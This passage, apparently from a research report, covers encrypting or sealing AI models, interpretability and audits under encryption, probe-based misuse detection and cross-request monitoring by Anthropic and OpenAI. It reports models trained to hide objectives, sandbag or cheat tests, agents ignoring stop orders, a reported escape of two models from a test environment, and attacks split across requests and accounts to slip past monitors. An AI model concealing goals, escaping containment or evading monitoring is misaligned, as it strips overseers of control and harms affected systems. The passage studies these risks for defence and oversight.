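5. It returns the new state to the operator, along with a readable output.

In a toy version, the state is a running total. C adds each input to the total and outputs whether the result is odd or even, and the controller encrypts the total by adding 60. If the total is 12, the operator stores 72 and a signature. When the operator enters 5, the controller checks the signature, subtracts 60, adds 5 to get 17, outputs "odd", and returns 77 with a new signature. If the operator had changed 72 to 73, the signature would not have matched and the controller would have stopped.

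The operator can still turn the mind off, copy it or restore it to an earlier state. Whoever sets up the controller could also keep the key. A quorum could create the key jointly so that no member ever had all of it, but they would have to do this before the mind was sealed.

### The cost of obfuscation

Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow computing by a factor of something like 10 billion, so one second of computing would take about 317 years. He therefore suggested obfuscating only a small controller and running most of the mind under homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing. Encrypted language models currently run about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones.

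The controller could also let an outside computer do most of the work and check a proof that the result is correct. Christiano thought the overhead might end up closer to 2 times than 100 times. The proof would not hide the mind's states, so the outside computer would still need to work on encrypted data. He said he would not be surprised if the whole system ran only 2 times slower, but he also found a slowdown of 10 or 10,000 times plausible. These were guesses about future technology, and he expected sealing to remain too expensive for most digital minds.

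Since then, obfuscation has improved more in theory than in practice. Researchers proposed the first versions in 2013, and others found ways to break them. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, though Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) described their method as far from ready for real use. Obfuscated programs could also be too large. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that in one early line of work, the program's size grew as s^10.92 for a formula of size s, later improved to s^5. Doubling the formula's size would make the program about 1,900 times larger in the first case and 32 times larger in the second. Under certain conditions, some newer methods come close to only doubling it.

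Existing obfuscation software can handle only tiny programs. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a list of its 16 outputs could replace it and hide its workings completely.

Those figures come from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), by one of the team's researchers, listed several gaps in its code at the time. For example, the code encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, and its security settings may have been too optimistic. According to PSE's *Machina iO*, the team aimed to reach 64 input bits, less than four tokens of a Llama-3 prompt, in the third quarter of 2026, but the page lists the roadmap as only 10% complete.

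Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that their method makes one stage of obfuscation at least 2^118 times faster. That stage now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. The rest is still so slow that if the improved stage took a billionth of a second, running the program once would take more than 30 million billion years. Christiano's figure of 10 billion is far too low for this method.

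### Broken seals and repeated lives

Christiano's second worry was security. The cryptography could rest on a false assumption, future computers could break it, or programmers could make mistakes. An attacker could also try trillions of inputs to find a bug in the home, or persuade the mind to reveal its own code.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice-based versions of iO, the main hope for resisting quantum computers, rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. AI may speed up the discovery of such flaws. According to Griffin's *The technology that keeps the whole internet safe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" in late November 2026 that AI companies had secret results that would break cryptography now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic announced some such weaknesses soon afterwards. An attacker could save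 a protected model today and break its protection decades later, so the protection would have to last as long as anyone kept a copy.

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop an operator from restoring a mind to an earlier state. The operator could save the mind's state, ask it for a favour, and, each time it refused, restore the saved state and reword the request. One wording might work after a billion attempts, and the mind would not remember the earlier requests.

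Christiano's remedy is a tamper-resistant chip with a counter. The chip signs each input together with the current count, then raises the count by one. Suppose the mind is at step 8. The chip signs question A with the number 8 and moves to 9. If the operator restores the mind to step 8 and tries question B, the chip signs B with 9, and the controller rejects it because step 8 requires an input signed with 8. A trusted outside organisation could do the same job if the operator contacted it before every new input.

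However, the operator owns the machines and could attack the chip physically, as researchers did with Intel's and AMD's enclaves. An operator with the chip's signing key could sign both questions with the number 8.

Christiano also describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. Each step uses 100 of these devices. The controller converts the new input and a list of 100 devices for the next step into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the operator must reveal from one device. Rerunning the step with a different input would produce a different string, so it would require both secrets from at least one device.

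A version that uses small quantum computers might avoid the need to trust a manufacturer. He gave the idea at least an 85% chance of working, but said it needed more research. It would not stop an attacker whose quantum computer was large enough to run the whole mind.

### What no one could check

A developer could read a sealed mind's answers but could not look inside it for a dangerous goal it had learned to conceal. Testing its behaviour would also be harder. Evaluators often run a model many times from the same state, changing one detail such as whether it appears to be observed. The counter would block this because returning to the same state is rewinding. The developer could not repair the mind either, because the controller would reject an edited state. The developer could turn the mind off, but only on machines under the developer's control.

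No one could check a sealed mind for suffering either. If the builder of its environment made a mistake, or deliberately built a prison, obfuscation would protect that environment too. Unless the builder had blocked the mind's outputs, it could complain through them, but no one could compare the complaint with its activations. The mind could also create and mistreat other minds, the kind of abuse that led Bostrom and Shulman to suggest monitoring private thoughts.

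It would make sense to study a model thoroughly before encrypting it, but this requires a readable copy. Anyone who has that copy can run it instead of the encrypted version, which defeats the purpose of encrypting the model. Training under encryption would leave no readable copy, but even if it became practical, it would rule out most of the inspection that should come first.

Destroying the unsealed copies might also harm the mind by removing a way to revive it later. Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. They suggest that a storage budget of around 0.1% of the cost of running a system may be reasonable. Developers could store sealed copies instead, but someone would have to keep the counter chips working, perhaps for centuries.

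### Partial disclosure

A developer and a model could agree before sealing that the controller would release a few measurements. For example, the controller might run a small classifier to check the activations for signs of deception and output only "yes" or "no". But the developer would have to choose the test in advance and could not improve it later if it missed something. Agreement is also weak evidence that the arrangement is fair or safe. A system with dangerous goals has good reason to refuse a useful test, and a developer can train a system to agree to anything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent does not reliably protect an AI.

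Trusted third parties could be more flexible. The controller could also encrypt each state under a threshold key held by, say, a safety agency, a court and an advocate for the model. A quorum could then open the state if there were signs of danger or distress, and apply new tests as researchers developed them. But these key holders would be as vulnerable to governments and thieves as any other quorum. Using an inspector that forgets what it has seen would limit what the key holders learned, provided they could confirm that it kept no other record.

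Sealing only some of a model's states might be enough. Chalmers distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a neural network stores in its weights, from active thoughts, which appear in its activations. A developer could keep the weights readable and seal certain runs, such as periods when the model is not working for anyone. The developer could still study the model's lasting goals on another copy. The text of the sealed runs would also have to stay secret, because the developer could use it with the weights to recompute the activations. The model might plan something harmful during a sealed run, so it would have to discard its memories of the run or let someone check them.

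For now, a developer that takes the question of model privacy seriously could limit which employees may read a model's activations and record when and why they do. This would be much cheaper than encryption, though it would not protect the model from the company as a whole. But the case for giving current models privacy is weak, and reading activations lets researchers look for evidence that a model has interests at all.

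### A mind with a lost key

Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* described a puzzle invented by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone simulates your brain under homomorphic encryption and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer just turns random-looking numbers into other random-looking numbers. The puzzle is whether it still produces your consciousness.

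The argument that an encrypted simulation can be conscious starts by assuming that the unencrypted simulation would be. Encrypting it should not change that if the key is on the desk, because decrypting the results would give exactly the thoughts that the unencrypted simulation would have had. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, nor should repeating the move until the key is light years away. Destroying the key at that distance should not suddenly end the experience here. The argument concludes that the computer would be conscious even if no key existed.

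A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Some philosophers would reject the first because they think that only living things can be conscious. Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must constantly turn microscopic fluctuations into permanent records, in a way that no one could fully separate from its thinking. If so, an ordinary digital simulation would probably not be conscious, encrypted or not. He says he does not know whether the idea is correct, but offers it because it would resolve several puzzles.

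Another objection is that the same ciphertext could represent different minds. In the toy cipher, 72 means 12 if the key is 60, but 17 if the key is 55. If every string of numbers could represent every possible mind, it would be hard to say which mind the computer was producing. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular person. In practical encryption schemes, though, the key is much shorter than the data, so almost every wrong key would produce noise instead of another mind.

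If the encrypted simulation is conscious, an inspector without the key could not feasibly work out what it was experiencing, even from a complete description of the computer. Some people conclude that there must be more to reality than physics. Critics reply that a fact can be very hard to calculate and still depend entirely on physics, as a rainbow's appearance depends on light and water. The critics have the better argument, but the inspector faces the same limit either way.

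In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, an online discussion of the talk, one commenter argues that losing the key destroys the proof of consciousness but not the consciousness. Another suggests that an encrypted mind becomes exponentially less conscious as its key gets longer. If each extra bit halved the amount of consciousness, a 128-bit key would make the mind's suffering count about 10^38 times less. A company could then excuse almost any cruelty to a model by encrypting the model, which is a good reason not to base welfare rules on this idea.

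If there is a reasonable chance that encrypted minds can be conscious, an operator retiring one should stop the computation before destroying the key. Otherwise, the mind could keep suffering for as long as the computer runs, and no one would be able to detect it. A host that sees only ciphertext also cannot tell whether a customer is running payroll software or a mind, so an inspector would have to examine the program before the customer encrypts it, or someone would have to keep a key for later checks. Even with the key, the inspector would need a way to recognise suffering. Chalmers thinks that logging consciousness would be harder than logging beliefs and goals, because it may require a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to experience.

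## Interpretability when activations are encrypted

When customers' prompts are encrypted, a developer with plaintext weights can still do most interpretability research, because it can examine every activation that its own prompts produce. It cannot read only the activations from customers' conversations, which matter if the model behaves differently in real use than in tests.

### What each technique needs

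Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey a long list of interpretability methods. The main ones need different things from a model:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether the user is asking about weapons. Training a probe takes many labelled examples, but using it takes only the activations from one run.
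- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes an activation as a mix of a few "features" out of many thousands, which researchers then try to name. It learns the features from a large number of activations, and it includes a nonlinear step that sets weak features to zero.
- Attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. The usual methods need gradients, which means working backwards through the model after the run.
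- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Both require the power to alter a run.
- Weight analysis looks for structure in the weights themselves and needs no prompt at all.

The table is for a researcher who wants to study a customer's run. In the second column, the server has the plaintext weights and the customer holds the key.

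| Technique | Homomorphic encryption | Enclave | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Works, but only the customer can read the score | Works if the approved code includes it | Impossible |
| Sparse autoencoder | Works slowly, after training on other, readable runs | Works if the approved code includes it | Impossible |
| Attribution | Possible, but needs an encrypted backward pass | Works if the approved code includes it | Rough estimates from many edited prompts |
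| Patching and steering | Works, but only the customer sees the effect | Works if the approved code allows it | Impossible |
| Weight analysis | Unaffected | Unaffected for a developer with its own copy | Impossible |

Under homomorphic encryption, steering requires the least computation of these methods, because adding a fixed list of numbers to a ciphertext takes a single operation. It is also a risk, because the server's operator could steer a customer's answer without being able to read it, and the customer would have trouble noticing.

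Nonlinear steps take much longer than linear ones under encryption. In *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025) timed one encrypted feed-forward layer of GPT-2 at 62.21 seconds with its nonlinear function and 14.86 seconds without it. A sparse autoencoder has a similar nonlinear step, but it comes after the autoencoder has scored the features, so the key holder can decrypt the raw scores and set the weak ones to zero on an ordinary computer.

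Attribution needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. In Felid, the encrypted fine-tuning system, the backward pass took about 70% as long as the forward pass, so attribution might take about 1.7 times as long as running the model. This is a modest increase, but running the model under encryption is already thousands of times too slow for routine use.

An enclave solves the speed problem, but any new analysis changes the program's measurement, so someone has to approve the new version before researchers can run it.

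Researchers who can see only a model's outputs have to use indirect methods. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks use a large number of queries to estimate gradients, which researchers with access to the model could compute exactly and immediately. Other attacks find prompts that break an open model, in the hope that they will also break the closed one.

### One probe and 4,096 probes

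Llama-3-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 activations, h. A linear probe has a list of 4,096 weights, w, and a constant, b, and it computes

score = w·h + b.

To compute the dot product w·h, a server multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. With CKKS, it can do all the multiplications in one operation, but the 4,096 products are then in separate slots. To add them up, the server repeatedly rotates the list and adds the rotated copy to the unrotated one.

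For example, with activations (5, 6, 7, 8) and probe weights (1, 0, 2, 1), multiplying slot by slot gives (5, 0, 14, 8). Rotating this by two places gives (14, 8, 5, 0), and adding the two lists gives (19, 8, 19, 8). Rotating that by one place gives (8, 19, 8, 19), and adding again gives 27, the correct total, in every slot. Each rotation and addition doubles the number of products summed in each slot, so four activations need two such steps and 4,096 need 12. At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured on an A100, one multiplication and 12 rotations would take about 28 milliseconds. Cachemir takes 97 seconds to generate one token on the same kind of chip, so the probe would add almost no time.

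Running many probes together takes even less computation per probe. Garimella and colleagues compared two ways of multiplying an encrypted list by a table the size of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward layer, which is like running more than 14,000 probes at once. Adding up each row separately took 24,579 rotations, while a version of the diagonal method took 272.

The key holder then has to decrypt the result and decide how much of it to share. If the key holder tells an auditor only whether the score is above zero, the auditor learns at most one bit about the activations. That bit can still be sensitive, for example if it reveals whether a patient is asking about an abortion.

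An exact score reveals far more, because it gives the auditor an equation. Suppose there are only two activations, and the auditor's probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with b = 0. If the scores are 8 and −2, then

h₁ + h₂ = 8 and h₁ − h₂ = −2.

Adding the equations gives 2h₁ = 6, so the activations are 3 and 5. In the same way, 4,096 exact scores from one activation list are enough to recover the whole list if the probes are linearly independent, meaning that no probe is a weighted sum of the others. CKKS adds small errors, so the recovered numbers would be slightly wrong, or very wrong if some probes were nearly identical.

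Anyone who recovers a model's activations can often recover the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. They also built a method that reconstructs the exact prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every position. They left to future work an efficient method for recovering the whole prompt from the last position alone, which is possible in principle.

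Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different method on GPT-2. Its most accurate version recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. Most of its mistakes were in common function words, so it usually recovered names and subjects correctly. When they ran Nikolaou and colleagues' method for comparison, it recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token.

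An auditor who has the weights may need far fewer than 4,096 scores. The auditor could compute the scores that every possible first token would give, keep the token whose scores match, and then do the same for the second token. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a few accurate scores at each position could be enough to identify the right one.

An auditor who can choose the threshold can also use repeated yes-or-no answers to estimate the score closely. Each answer can halve the range in which the score might lie, so 20 answers can narrow it to about a millionth of its original size. A safe arrangement therefore has to fix the threshold as well as the probe.

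Privacy researchers have long studied this problem. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes attackers who turn published statistics into a system of approximate equations and solve it to recover people's private records. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) cites the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, the general rule that giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy. Rounding the scores or adding noise lets a key holder answer more questions safely, but not an unlimited number. The key holder would have to keep a running total of what it has released about each run to all auditors, since they could pool their answers.

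Secret weights can leak in the same way. Casper and colleagues warn that releasing the products of weights and activations may allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having a process to settle disputes.

### Fixed tests and open-ended searches

The safest tests under encryption are those that all parties agree on in advance. For example, a bank and its regulator could agree on a probe that tests whether a model represents an applicant's ethnicity while assessing a loan. They would fix the probe's weights, the layer it reads and the threshold, and the key holder would release only a yes or no.

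A negative result from one probe is weak evidence, however. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the auditor has to try many classifiers to establish this, because the model might represent the user's politics in a way that a single agreed probe misses, and trying more classifiers leaves less of the encrypted information secret.

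Researchers also often don't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder, it noticed several about governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. People could have agreed on the right test beforehand only if they already suspected the behaviour.

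One proposed compromise, which Casper and colleagues describe, gives auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their analysis on these, then submit it to run on the real model and data. They could catch bugs in their code this way, but a mock model won't have the real model's unexpected properties.

The approach is more promising if the prompts are secret but the weights are not. Researchers can then use the developer's own copy as a perfect substitute for the deployed model and study it freely with artificial prompts. When they find something worrying, they can turn it into a fixed test and ask to run it on customers' encrypted conversations. They would still miss behaviour that appears only in conversations unlike their artificial prompts.

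Exploratory analysis can miss features even when nothing is encrypted. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to compute a simple feature and a complicated one equally reliably. The simple feature explained more than half of the variation in the activations the researchers examined, and the complicated one only about 5%. Researchers looking for the strongest patterns would find the simple feature first and might never notice the other. If they then drew up a fixed list of tests from what they had found, those tests would miss the complicated feature too. The paper uses homomorphic encryption as the extreme case, in which an observer would find no meaningful pattern.

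### How much internal access adds

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits in January 2024. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading closed models had until then worked mainly with inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gave more weight to such black-box tests, calling black-box access the minimum an audit needs and arguing that its results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, and researchers have since started to measure what internal access adds.

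One way to measure it is an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective without knowing it in advance. Such games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

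Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

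The best tool raised this to 58.0% without internal access. It had a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models given the stronger kind, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. One problem was that the investigator couldn't always use what it saw. One autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator still failed to discover that the model was cheating on programming tests.

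Some apparent benefits of internal access may come from asking better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. For example, a model might approve a risky action only if oversight was low and logging was off. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to explain a false one, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

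When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they lied or gave no explanation, gradient-based methods improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and the other tools did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts were in the prompt. This complicates encrypted audits, because gradient-based methods also need a backward pass.

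These models had artificial behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, misleading input names caused the model Gemma-3-27B to misread a line of code and give the wrong range for a random number. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

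Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and used an AI predictor to judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of three tools that read activations than it did from the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. The researchers did not test steering or patching, which can show causes directly by changing activations during a run.

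Results from narrower studies are similarly mixed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clear success: researchers used features to identify the objectives planted in two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. But they compared prompts that triggered each objective with ordinary ones, so they already knew where to look. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that probes were more promising than black-box methods for catching models that deliberately underperform, but gave false alarms.

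*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) found that probes for security flaws in code scored a flawed function above its corrected version 61 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did only slightly better than the best way of asking a model directly, and the difference was not always statistically significant. For detecting made-up facts, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its own output worked as well as probes or better in every model above 410 million weights. Steering did not correct these errors in any of the seven models tested.

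For now, auditors probably lose less when they can't see activations than when they can't run a model on prompts of their choice and read its answers. A key holder who refuses to release activations can still allow a useful audit by letting auditors test the model freely. Most of the evidence comes from models far less capable than the current leaders, and better tools could change this conclusion.

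The remaining obstacle is time. Karvonen and colleagues needed 5 to 15 edited prompts to explain one behaviour. Ten edited prompts with 30 answers each would require 300 answers. On a server like Cachemir, where a 100-word answer takes three and a half hours, generating them would take about six weeks, and longer if the weights were encrypted too. Auditors of a model with secret weights would do much better with an enclave.

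### Probes in everyday use

Probes are used in practice to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led the company to use probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. A second language model could read every prompt instead, but this can double the cost of a service. A probe uses activations that the main model has already computed, and in the paper's tests it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a second model.

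Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. If ten consecutive tokens in a million-token prompt score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0001, and the probe misses the attack. The researchers instead averaged over every run of ten tokens and took the highest result, here 10. The table compares both kinds of probe against having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the prompts.

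| | Simple averaging probe | Probe using short windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another AI disguised missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

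The better probe still missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks. It also wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in ten million. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

A probe like this could run inside an enclave with almost no extra computation. For Llama-3-8B, a linear probe would add 4,096 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 8 billion. The approved program could send an alarm out of the enclave while keeping the prompt inside. Under homomorphic encryption, however, the alarm would be a ciphertext that only the customer could decrypt, and a customer planning a cyberattack would not report it.

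The second model would have to be in an enclave too, because it reads the prompts. Customers would also want to know what the probe detects. Its weights are a list of numbers, and a developer could replace a probe for cyberattacks with one for political dissent without changing any other part of the program. To prevent this, the enclave's measurement would have to cover the probe's weights, and someone the customers trust would have to test the probe. Publishing the weights would let anyone run those tests, but it would also help attackers who have a copy of the model practise evading the probe.

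Keeping the probe accurate would be harder. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs partly on samples of real traffic, with personal details removed, as examples of harmless requests. A developer that cannot read its customers' prompts has no such samples unless some customers volunteer them. It also cannot review the attacks its probe missed, so it may learn about a new way of disguising attacks only after someone has used it successfully.

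## Detecting misuse without reading prompts and answers

A safety classifier that checks one request at a time will miss an attack whose pieces each look harmless. To catch it, a provider has to compare many requests, which normally means storing them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system that compares requests without letting the company's own staff read the text.

### Harm that shows only across requests

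Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one of them might look like just an oddly worded question. Larger campaigns are harder to spot. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, dividing the work among several AI agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next.

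An attacker may send requests from someone else's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions thefts of business customers' credentials. A thief's requests appear to come from a trusted customer, and the main clue may be that they differ from what that customer usually asks.

A model can cause harm that no person intends. For example, a model working as an agent on a long task with tools may keep going after its user has told it to stop, which OpenAI lists among the risks that can develop over the course of a task. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that in July 2026 two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models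 in most internal and external settings. It helps to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its answers, because a monitor is more likely to catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose 100,000 accounts use a model and attackers control 10 of them. One attacker has stolen an engineering firm's login and is using an agent to try to break into another company. The agent splits the job into 40 requests about weaknesses in a piece of software, remote access, and what security tools can detect. Axios reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, used a similar example when explaining the problem to reporters. The firm's own engineers also ask about these topics, so suppose an attacker is only 1.3 times as likely as an honest user to make each request.

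The odds that an account is in an attacker's hands start at about 1 to 10,000. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.3, so after n requests

odds = 1.3ⁿ / 10,000.

After one request, the probability of an attack is only about 0.013%. After 40, it is 78% (odds of 3.6 to 1). Real requests are not independent, because someone who asks one security question is likely to ask another, so the evidence would build up more slowly than this.

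The monitor also has to link the requests. If the agent spreads them over eight stolen accounts, each sends five, and the odds for each account rise only to about 1 to 2,700. If it sends one request a day from a single account, a monitor with a 30-day window never covers more than 30 of them at once, and the probability never gets above 21%.

Zero data retention removes this history. The provider's software checks each request and then deletes the text, so the fortieth request looks no more suspicious than the first. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero retention. If those results include a score for every request, the company could add up the scores and might notice someone trying hundreds of variations. It would have more trouble detecting the 40 requests, because a question about remote access is more suspicious when it follows one about a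 weakness in the same software, and separate scores don't record that connection.

### Six months of changing rules

Anthropic's first approach was to store prompts and answers. From June 9, 2026, businesses with zero-retention agreements had to accept 30 days' storage if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If software flagged one, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days except conversations that its software had flagged or that the law required it to keep. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the text stayed with the cloud company.

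According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. The models had been on Bedrock for three days. Customers who had turned on data sharing for a whole account to use them then had to restore zero retention themselves.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but admitted that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while keeping the text hidden from OpenAI's staff.

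On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. The public beta opened on November 23. Evidently under strong commercial pressure, Anthropic was willing to do without records it had called essential in August for nearly three months, at least for those customers.

Other services hide the computation itself from the provider. Cohere introduced its enclave service, Model Vault, in September. Faisal reports that OpenAI introduced its own, Private Inference, at DevDay on September 29. OpenAI began the pilot on November 25.

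OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, while Private Inference is in a closed alpha test with no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September but does not seem to have published one. It has not disclosed Private Inference's technical design, pilot customers or price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report.

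### Deleting, locking and sealing

Deletion, customer-held keys and enclaves protect text at different moments. Deletion keeps it from courts and thieves after the run, but also from investigators. Customer-held keys protect the stored history, though the scanning software has to decrypt it to search it. An enclave protects the text during the run, but it can't compare one run with earlier ones unless the approved code saves encrypted records.

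凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), another Chinese report, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems as a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to being unable to see it. That is a fair description of an enclave's purpose, but it overstates what customer-held keys achieve, because a provider that reads every prompt during the run could also copy it. To hide text from its staff throughout and still catch the 40 requests, a provider would have to run the model in an enclave, store the records under the customer's key, and scan them in an enclave too. OpenAI may be moving toward this design, since it presents Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as parts of one package.

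Anthropic has disclosed more about how its system works. A request goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's service runs the model on the prompt, with the usual safety checks on each request.
2. The service sends a record to storage in the customer's own cloud account and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, encrypted under the customer's key.
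4. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records.
5. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations, but leaves out their text.
6. The customer's security team reviews the conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

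Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data. The September announcement mentioned flags going only to the customer. The difference matters because Anthropic needs its own signal in case the customer does nothing.

The customer's control is also limited. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the customer's own staff can't read the stored records directly because they are in a protected format. To review a flagged conversation, staff would need their own logs or a tool that opens the record. The system covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but it doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. The lack of automatic coverage for agent sessions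 is a notable gap because long-running agents are part of the reason for the system.

Holding the key also does not stop Anthropic's software from using it. Anthropic says it uses customer-managed keys for chats and files, and that every use appears in the customer's cloud logs. If a customer of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards withdrew the key, the scans would stop, and Anthropic would presumably have to cut off the customer's access to the model.

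| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the storage key | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
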